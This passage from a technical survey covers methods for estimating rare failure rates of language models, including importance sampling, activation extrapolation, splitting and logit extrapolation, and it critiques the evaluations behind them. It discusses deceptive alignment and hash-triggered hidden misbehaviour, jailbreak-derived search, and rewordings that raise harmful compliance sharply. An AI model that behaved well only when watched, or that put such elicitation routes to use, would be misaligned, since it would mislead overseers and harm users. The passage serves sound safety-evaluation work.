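P(C(M(x)) = 1)

when the behaviour is too rare to appear in the samples one can afford. D and C need exact definitions, but C can be complicated. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with YES.

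Their experiments use a much simpler rule C, which gives 1 when the model outputs a chosen target token t. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and at temperature 0 it always outputs the token with the highest logit. The same input therefore always gives the same output, so all the randomness comes from the input. The quantity to estimate is the share of inputs for which t has the highest logit.

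In each of the eight input distributions, the tokens at different positions are independent. One distribution produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and others produce jumbled English words, Spanish fragments or pieces of Python code. Another lists letters with random words ("A for American R for Return") and ends with a letter and "for", so the model should supply a word that starts with that letter.

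Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to find the true rate at which it produced each token. They usually picked 256 target tokens per model and distribution, with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 2^16 (65,536) model runs. If a token's true rate is one in ten million, direct sampling with that many runs has a 0.65% chance of producing it even once.

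### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the four methods are importance samplers. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position separately. If p_i(x_i) is the original probability of token x_i at position i, the proposal's probability is proportional to

p_i(x_i) × exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

The score s_i(x_i) approximates how much token x_i in position i raises the target's logit on average. ITGIS gets the scores from gradients, which measure how quickly the logit changes as the input changes. At T = 1, if one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the proposal multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7. A larger T keeps the proposal closer to the original distribution. Wu and Hilton chose T by trying nine values on 100 tokens with higher rates, between 10^-5 and 10^-3.

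ITGIS refines the scores and the samples in turn because each depends on the other. It begins with 256 inputs from the original distribution, calculates scores from them, draws 256 inputs from the new proposal, and so on for 256 rounds. The final estimate is the average of the estimates from every round.

ITGIS treats token positions separately, which is a weakness if the model responds to combinations of tokens. Suppose the target appears only when the last two tokens are identical. No token in either position helps by itself, so ITGIS has little basis for favouring some tokens over others.

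Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. It samples each input x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit. There are far too many possible inputs to calculate this for all of them, so MHIS takes a random walk through them. At each step it picks a position at random and uses the gradient there to propose a promising replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the replacement by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs, in the long run, in the right proportions. The method runs 32 walks at once, discards the first 1,024 steps of each and records the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 inputs. (The discarded steps take its real budget to one and a half times the nominal one.) The estimate is the weighted share of recorded inputs that produce the target, with weights proportional to exp(−M_t(x)/T) to undo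 the change in probabilities.

Wu and Hilton based MHIS's method of proposing replacements on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can calculate the weights. Like red-teaming, both samplers depend on finding an input that triggers the target, and they return an estimate of zero if they never find one.

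### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary samples, fit a distribution to its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target, so they don't need to find an input that produces it.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler method. For each input, it records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and estimates the probability that the target's logit reaches the highest. Wu and Hilton used GLD as a baseline, with a slightly modified formula. The method relies on the far tail of a normal curve, as an engineer would when predicting the strength of the weakest part in a million from 30 measurements.

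Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. For each input, it takes the vector of 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits. It whitens these vectors, which means transforming them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each whitened vector into a part a along one direction and a remainder b. That direction is the direction of the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target.

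If a and b are independent, any a could have occurred with any b. QLD therefore combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real samples into 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic ones. Its estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so QLD can sort the a's and quickly count how many fall inside instead of checking every pair.

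How much this helps depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give an example where a and b are independent standard normal variables.

| Condition for the behaviour | Samples needed at rate p | At one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| a is large | about 1/p | 1 billion |
| a + 2b is large | about 1/p^(5/9) | 100,000 |
| a + b is large | about 1/p^(1/2) | 32,000 |

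Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. For example, if a is standard normal and b is a² − 1, their correlation is zero even though a determines b. When a and b depend on each other, QLD's synthetic samples have the wrong distribution, and a larger sample doesn't correct it.

### Results against the true rates

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss. If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

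p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q, so a tenfold error costs the same at one in a million as at one in a billion. A tenfold overestimate costs 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7. (ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a blog post about the paper, swaps the two symbols in its version of the formula, which would make overestimates the more expensive ones.)

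An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method, model and distribution. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Best constant" means giving the same estimate for every token, which is roughly what direct sampling does when it finds nothing.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
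|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An 11-fold overestimate or a 3.8-fold underestimate would give a loss of 1.48, so even the best method is imprecise. Wu and Hilton also measured errors on a logarithmic scale. By that measure, with estimates adjusted in the same way, MHIS was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the best constant.

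ITGIS becomes less accurate as the model gets deeper, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being less linear and more sensitive to combinations of tokens. Accuracy also varies widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for the lists of letters and words, but 2.19 for Spanish, where QLD had a loss of 1.77. QLD had a lower loss than MHIS on Spanish in all three models. An evaluator with a new distribution and no true rates to compare against would not know which method was more accurate.

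ARC says more advanced sampling methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, may have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS, but that the researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in extrapolating from activations.

### Why look for methods that need no failing input?

Wu and Hilton's reason for that interest, even though the samplers performed better, is that some failing inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a particular code, so an importance sampler would estimate the probability as zero. But anyone who understands what the model does can treat the code as random and estimate the probability at 1 in 2^256.

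A less extreme version shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the first 30 bits of the input's hash match a stored pattern. The rate is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion. Searching for a failure with gradients is no better than direct sampling, because changing one token scrambles the whole hash. An analyst who could read the check in the model's weights would know the rate without ever triggering the misbehaviour.

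Wu and Hilton are particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only then. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every input it might receive in use a nonzero probability. The true rate of misbehaviour on that distribution could be tiny, and the triggering inputs might be impossible to find by search. Misbehaviour would also have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident on a random input.

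The second reason is that a developer can train a model to lower an estimate that varies smoothly with the model's weights. With an importance sampler, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. A method like QLD could lower the probability of failures that nobody has found. However, training might lower the estimate without lowering the actual failure rate, for instance by making a and b less independent, so the developer would need another way to check the result.

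QLD is still far from doing this reliably. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the samplers, because its independence assumption was wrong. Their test is also artificial because it looks for a single output token, which a developer could simply block if it were dangerous. The behaviours people worry about usually unfold over long outputs, and the tokens in a real prompt are not independent.

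### A calibration that needs the answer

Parulekar and Liu object to how Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates, because choosing a, b and c requires the true rates of other tokens in the same range. Wu and Hilton left out each token's own rate when adjusting its estimate, but the other 255 rates came from 4.3 billion runs, and an evaluator who could do that many runs wouldn't need the estimate.

The adjustment matters most for the importance samplers, which often return zero for the rarest tokens. The constant b turns every zero into a small positive number of about the right size, which improves the method's score even though that number didn't come from its samples. An evaluator could instead calibrate on more common tokens, whose rates direct sampling can measure, but would then have to assume that the same correction works for the rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu's results suggest that it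 often wouldn't, since QLD's estimates are too high and the error grows as the tokens get rarer.

They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p (the reverse of Wu and Hilton's notation), it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The integral sums a penalty over every value between the true rate and the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. Multiplying by q^(α−2) gives errors of the same ratio about the same penalty, whether the rate is high or low. Setting ε = 0 and α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, while α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

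| Size of the error | Either direction, α = 1.5 | Overestimate, α = 2 | Underestimate, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100-fold | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000-fold | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

These figures ignore ε, which changes them only slightly. But the penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With the value that Parulekar and Liu use for α = 2, the penalty for returning zero is about 3,000 when the true rate is one in a billion and about 30 million when it is one in 100,000. The absolute scores of methods that often return zero therefore reflect the scorer's choice of ε.

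### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Splitting relies on small random changes, which are awkward to make in text because there is nothing halfway between two words. GA-AMLS makes them in the model's activations instead, where any small change is possible.

The method first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and whitens the activations from just before the final steps. It then fits a distribution to the whitened activations, with each coordinate following an independent Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed curve compared with the normal earlier. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target becomes the output when the score reaches zero.

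The splitting then works as in the previous section, with 2,000 activations as the particles. Each level is set at the score that the top 40% reach. At each stage, every activation makes 900 small moves, which combine random noise with a push towards more typical activations. Estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 stages, since 0.4^23 is about 0.7 in a billion.

GA-AMLS avoids most estimates of zero, but it measures the rate under the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. It also still partly has QLD's problem because it assumes that the coordinates are independent, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge.

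The shape of the assumed tail can greatly affect the estimates. In a test of several distributions on 12 rare tokens, with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, 92% of the estimates from a normal distribution were at least 1,000 times too low. With Student t distributions, that share fell to 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and zero at three. On the two other input distributions tested, the choice of tail made much less difference.

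### How the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu then compared all the methods except GLD on Wu and Hilton's test, without adjusting the estimates. The table gives average losses.

| Penalty | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
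| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 21,000 |
| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance samplers came first in the original comparison but now come last under both penalties, because their estimates of zero are penalised. QLD improved partly because Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the public code that chooses its direction. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but hadn't expected them to affect the results.

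Whether QLD or GA-AMLS has the lower loss depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. When it penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. When it penalises underestimates more, QLD has the lower loss in all 24. QLD's estimates are usually too high, and this second loss penalises a 1,000-fold overestimate less than a tenfold underestimate. GA-AMLS is more accurate on average, but its estimates are sometimes far too low.

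Parulekar and Liu conclude that a conservative audit of catastrophic risks might prefer QLD because it overestimates, while an application where false alarms are a serious problem might prefer GA-AMLS. But QLD doesn't reliably overestimate. Under the heavier penalty, even an estimate of 100% for a rate of one in a billion gives a loss of less than 20. QLD's average loss for hexadecimal inputs on the two-layer model was about 14,600, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low.

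Running a method again wouldn't expose such errors, so an evaluator could easily mistake consistent estimates for accurate ones. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for each of 264 tokens. Repeated GA-AMLS estimates for one token typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied from token to token by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and distribution.

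The "true" rates are uncertain as well. For a token with a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, even with equal penalties. Its advantage is mainly in the rarer half of the range. Among tokens more common than about one in two million, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

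Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as a method for estimating risk, not for certifying safety. Neither it nor the four earlier methods provides an upper bound that holds at a stated confidence level.

### Estimating a rate without running any samples

QLD and GA-AMLS fit a distribution to the activations near the end of a network. ARC's more ambitious idea is to calculate that distribution from the weights, starting at the input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to every result, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

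The method describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

For example, suppose two independent standard normal inputs each pass through a ReLU. Standard formulas give each output a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, without any sampling. If the next layer adds the two outputs, their means and variances add too, so the sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68.

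The exact probability that the sum exceeds 3 is 1.8%. A normal distribution with that mean and variance gives 0.38%, because it doesn't account for the sum's skew towards high values. The third cumulant measures this skew, and including the standard correction for it raises the estimate to 1.7%.

Wu and colleagues apply the same two steps to every layer of a large network. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants in a simple way. To calculate how the fixed function changes them, the method approximates the function with a series of polynomials and drops the smaller terms. It keeps cumulants up to a chosen order K. A higher K takes more computation but reduces the error in wide networks, where the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n (the number of neurons per layer) grows.

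For a network of width n, direct sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². Each run takes about n² operations, so the total is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that a version of their method needs only about n/ε² operations, fewer by a factor of about n. The proof covers networks with random weights, normally distributed inputs and a fixed number of layers, in the limit of large width. It also requires the activation functions to be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, and ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

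In tests with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method outperformed direct sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method's approximation errors build up from layer to layer, whereas the error of direct sampling doesn't depend on depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code does less well on running time.

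Wu and colleagues measured how often an output crossed a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. They compared their method, keeping cumulants up to the third order, with direct sampling on a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. For probabilities of about two in a million, the method's relative error was below 30%. Direct sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that. The method was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of about two in 100 million. For rarer events, nothing they tried did much better than guessing zero.

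One alternative fitted a normal distribution to sampled values, much as GLD does. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, as in the two-neuron example. Another alternative, which estimated the third cumulant from samples, was more accurate, but less accurate than the method that calculates it from the weights.

### From random networks to trained ones

These results don't yet apply to a language model. A transformer has components that an MLP lacks, and its inputs are text, not normally distributed numbers. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only from examples, such as real user messages, as an open problem.

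Training is probably the greater obstacle. The method can ignore high-order cumulants because random weights mix many small, unrelated contributions, whose sum tends to be approximately normal. Training instead selects weights for what they do together. For example, a set of neurons that responds to one particular phrase might produce an activation that is almost always zero and occasionally very large. Its first few cumulants would give little information about how often the large values occur, although this is the kind of rare behaviour an evaluator would want to measure.

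Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the guarantees cover only random networks and the small network stopped being random as it learned. They suggest separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, and think that finding the structure will probably require access to the history of the training run. They also conjecture that, with such access, analysing a network's weights can always match or beat sampling, though the evidence so far comes from untrained networks. If the conjecture is right, one could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

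## Estimating how often a fixed query produces a rare output

Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input, so only the choice of input was random. A chatbot normally picks its words at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. The elicitation probability, which some papers call query risk, is the probability that a sampled response to one fixed query shows the behaviour. Importance sampling is better suited to estimating this probability than to estimating the failure rate over all users' messages, because an evaluator with the model's weights can calculate the probability of any response.

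### One response or 10,000

Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using jailbreaks. For each query, they generated one greedy response from each model, always choosing the most probable next token, and 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.0. A small language model trained as a judge scored all of the almost 16 million responses.

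| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one greedy response per query, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear equally safe, but they are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 responses. The right-hand column shows the percentage of queries that produced at least one harmful response, which isn't a failure rate. A query that produced one harmful response in 10,000 counts the same as a query that produced 5,000, and the percentage can't fall as the number of responses grows.

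False alarms by the judge could account for part of the rise. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of queries would get at least one flag in 10,000 responses, even if the model never failed. Only 17.9% of queries got a flag with Olmo, so this judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's responses can't be much above 2 in 100,000, if it is similar for every query. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses would explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points. But all of Olmo's flags could be false, and no method that relies on this judge can measure a rate of harm far below its false-alarm rate.

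### A less safe version as the proposal

Angell and colleagues use a modified version of the model as the proposal distribution to estimate each query's elicitation probability with fewer responses. They shift the model's activations while it writes, which makes it refuse less often without retraining. A stronger shift makes harmful responses more common but less like those the original model would give, so the importance weights vary more.

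To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the original model takes over after a set number of tokens and finishes the response. Each token it writes has a ratio of 1, so if the modified version writes only the first 20 tokens of a 200-token response, the weight is a product of 20 ratios instead of 200. However, the original model may go back to refusing once it takes over.

The method also mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. This caps the weight of each response, but the cap grows exponentially with the response's length. If the two models are mixed equally, the cap is about a million after 20 tokens. In a test of 1,000 responses, a single harmful one with a weight of a million would make the estimated probability at least 1,000, though a probability can't exceed 1. Such a response is extremely unlikely, but mixing doesn't rule it out.

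The strength of the shift, the handover point and the share of the original model in the mixture all need values. Angell and colleagues choose them by an adapted cross-entropy method, using about 31 of the 313 queries:

1. Generate responses with many randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the harmful responses, and weight each by how probable it is under the original model compared with the settings that produced it.
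3. For every candidate setting, calculate the average log probability of the kept responses, using those weights.
4. Choose the setting with the highest average.

This amounts to minimising D, the divergence that determines how many samples importance sampling needs. Step 3 takes little compute because it scores existing responses instead of generating new ones. But the procedure needs some harmful responses to start from, and it gives one setting for all 313 queries, although different queries may fail in different ways.

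With the chosen setting, 500 to 1,000 responses per query gave estimates that broadly matched those from 10,000 direct samples, hence the claimed 10- to 20-fold reduction in samples. The method also did at least as well as direct sampling on 40 harmless but leading queries, where failure meant flattering the user or inventing facts. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was much rarer than invented facts.

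The method requires the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. In their formula for reasoning models, the weight includes a ratio for every token of the reasoning. With thousands of tokens, the weights could vary far more than they did in these tests.

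### What 10,000 responses can check

The reference values are themselves estimates from direct sampling. The table gives their 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

| Harmful responses in 10,000 | 95% interval for the rate, per 10,000 | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

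Angell and colleagues give the middle interval as an example, but they print it as 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-4, which puts the upper limit below the lower one. The upper limit should be 1.8 × 10^-3.

The paper's abstract says that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 10^-4. At that rate, 10,000 direct samples produce one harmful response on average, so the reference estimate they provide has a relative standard error of 100%. Agreement with this reference shows that the 500-sample estimate is in roughly the right range, but not that it is accurate. At rates of 1% the reference estimates are accurate, but direct sampling also needs few samples.

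The comparison leaves out queries that never produced a harmful response and so have a reference of zero. This removes about a quarter of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo, leaving only 56 Olmo queries. It also biases the remaining references upward. If a query's true rate is one in 100,000, there is a 9.5% chance that 10,000 responses include at least one harmful response. The query then enters the comparison with a reference of at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate looks at least ten times too low.

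Angell and colleagues also raise any estimate below one in a million to that value so that they can take its logarithm. When the true rate is one in 10,000, direct sampling with 500 responses finds no rare outputs 95% of the time. If the error comparison uses the one-in-a-million floor, those estimates of zero count as 100 times too low, but with a floor of one in 100,000 they would count as only ten times too low. The measured error of direct sampling at small budgets therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of floor.

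The smallest non-zero estimate that the paper lists is 5.0 × 10^-12, for one query to Phi-4. Finding no harmful responses in 10,000 can only show that the rate is below about 3 × 10^-4, which is 60 million times as high. At the estimated rate, one failure would be expected in 200 billion responses, equivalent to 80 days of ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025. Importance sampling, which draws responses from a modified version of the model, can return an estimate this small when it finds a single harmful response that the original model is extremely unlikely to give. With 500 samples, one such response with a weight of 2.5 × 10^-9 would produce this estimate. The original model might be far more likely to fail in another way that the modified version rarely does, and the estimate would then be much too low.

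### Rewording the query

Angell and colleagues also asked Grok-3, another language model, for 25 ordinary rewordings of each query. Grok-3 refused four of the 313 queries, which left 309 queries and 7,725 rewordings. Rewording a query often changed its estimated elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording to 0.28 with the worst rewording.

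Direct sampling can easily confirm the higher number. In 200 new responses to each of the worst rewordings, the share of harmful responses agreed well with the estimates. A separate check used 100 queries, with 100 responses to each. Replacing the original queries with their worst rewordings raised the share of queries with at least one harmful response from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These comparisons set the worst of 25 rewordings against a single original, so they don't show the effect of a typical rewording.

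Nobody has confirmed the lower rate of 1.3 × 10^-7, so the apparent two-million-fold increase is uncertain. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly contain no harmful ones, but judging from that result alone, the original rate could be as high as 3 × 10^-4. Even then, the increase would be over 900-fold.

A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the rate for the request as a whole. If users used the 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone would bring the average rate to at least 0.28/25, or 1.1%, whatever the true rate for the original. An evaluator estimating how often the model helps with a request has to sample wordings as well as responses.

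The rewordings also served as a test of prediction. Angell and colleagues put 30% of them in an evaluation set and used the rest to represent queries that arrive after release. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with an elicitation probability no higher than τ. If n new queries are independent draws from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds τ, a batch of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. When F was taken from the evaluation set, the predictions closely matched the results in the other set.

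This was an easy test, though. The paper describes a random split of the 7,725 rewordings, and if no other rule applied, nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of one in the evaluation set. The chance that all 25 versions of a query fall in the same set is about one in 7,500. Importance sampling also supplied the values for both sets, so the values could still match if an error affected both equally. F also gives no information about rates above the highest one in the evaluation set, and forecasters use extreme-value theory for those.

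### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model, but without importance weights. It blends the two models' logits at each token:

blended logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe version.

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. Harmful responses are common at low α, so a few rollouts are enough to measure their rate. The method then extrapolates the trend to α = 1.

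The method starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts at each step, until at least half of the responses comply with the harmful request. It then moves back up with as many as 100 rollouts per step, and stops when a step produces no compliant response. The logarithm of the compliance rate is roughly linear in α when the rate is below 50%, so the method fits a line and reads off its value at α = 1.

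Suppose the rate is 30% at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the line reaches 3 in 10,000 at α = 1. But the 3% might come from three compliant responses out of 100. If the true rate at 0.6 were 1.5%, the line would be steeper and would reach about 4 in 100,000 at α = 1, an eighth of the first estimate. More points reduce this error, but the line always has to extend past the largest α at which a compliant response was observed.

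The straight line is only an observed pattern, and it may not hold for a model that fails in several ways. Suppose, as in the earlier importance-sampling example, that the original model produces failure A once in a million responses and failure B once in 100,000. The less safe version produces A half the time and B almost never. Nearly all failures are then A at every α where failures are common enough to measure, so the line gives an estimate of one in a million for the original model. The true rate is 11 times as high, the same error as in the earlier example.

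The test used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark. The experimenters kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 rollouts, then split these by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts. They measured how well each method separated the two groups using the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random request the model complied with than to a random request from the other group. Logit path extrapolation matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it beat importance sampling.

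AUROC depends only on how a method ranks requests, so a method whose estimates were all 1,000 times too low would get the same score. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, not to measuring their risk. Plots for individual requests do compare the predicted rate with the rate from 100,000 rollouts, which can check rates down to a few in 100,000. The importance sampler in the comparison drew every response entirely from the less safe version, without the handover or the tuned mixture, so the result doesn't show how the method would compare with Angell and colleagues' full procedure.

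An evaluator needs a second version of the model in which the failure is common, and the logits of both versions at every token. Developers usually have such a version because they can save a copy of the model before safety training. The judge can be any pass/fail test, including an automated attempt to make the model fail over several turns of conversation.

### Spending more runs on promising beginnings

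Liu and colleagues use only the original model, without a less safe version. They adapt Weighted Ensemble sampling, a form of splitting that physicists and chemists use to simulate molecules. It avoids the small random changes that make splitting awkward in text, because copies of an unfinished response become different as the model picks the rest of each copy's words at random.

Suppose the model has written the first few words of 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look as if they might turn harmful. The method puts these ten in one bin and the other 990 in another. It then replaces them with 500 randomly drawn copies of the ten and 500 responses drawn at random from the 990. Each bin keeps its total weight, so each copy in the suspicious bin has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002 and each response in the other bin has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The model writes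 a few more words of each response, and the method sorts them again.

If five of the 500 suspicious copies and no other responses turn out harmful, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would have finished each of the ten suspicious partial responses only once, with about a 10% chance of seeing any harm. If a harmful response comes from the bin that looked safe, it has only about twice the weight it would have in direct sampling. The method therefore handles binning errors like this far better than a proposal distribution that almost never produces the failure.

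The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the bins, but poorly chosen bins make it very noisy. Early in the response, Liu and colleagues grouped partial responses by the model's internal activations, because a judge has little to score in a few opening words. Later in the response, they grouped them by the judge's score.

Liu and colleagues' main test used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and counted a story as a failure if a classifier rated it as highly toxic. From just over a million direct samples, they estimated a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000 for one prompt. They then ran each method dozens of times, with 14,336 samples per run. The direct sampling row in the table is derived from that reference rate. The tuned proposal is their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns to predict which partial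 responses will fail.

| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs, per 100,000 | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Tuned proposal | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
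| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

The reference rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories. Its 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 2.1 per 100,000, which includes every average in the table except the one from random bins. The standard deviations are therefore more informative than the closeness of each average to the reference, which Liu and colleagues emphasise. Direct sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples to match the accuracy of the best version of Weighted Ensemble. That is a modest gain, and this version's typical error in one run was still larger than the rate itself. The tuned proposal and twisted sequential Monte Carlo did worse than direct sampling by the same measure, although they returned zero far less often.

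A second test used StrongREJECT queries on larger models, with 1,024 samples per run. For three queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates from Weighted Ensemble differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%, while those from the tuned proposal differed by 31% to 129%. The harmful responses weren't especially rare, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, and each average came from only five runs. The test probably also understates how well the tuned proposal can work. The proposal is meant to produce harmful responses more often than the original model, but for the query with a reference rate of 3.8%, only 1.9% of its responses were harmful. The implementation evidently didn't reproduce the less safe version of the model that Angell and colleagues relied on.

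Weighted Ensemble samples stay useful if the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold and then lowered it, which raised the reference rate on another story prompt from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000. When the bins were based on activations, the old Weighted Ensemble samples gave estimates within a few per cent of the new rate. The proposal-based methods gave estimates less than half the new rate, because they had concentrated on responses that met the old definition. A developer who expects to revise a harm policy may value reusable samples more than the twofold gain.

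The version that uses activations requires access to the model's internals. The version that uses only the judge's score can be run on any model whose responses the evaluator can stop and continue from the same point, but it was less accurate than direct sampling in the toxic-story test.

### Rewriting one response over and over

Physicists have another method that never looks inside the model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to an 8-million-parameter story model. They chose one prompt and asked how often its 100-token continuation would be very hard to read. Their score was a standard readability formula:

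4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

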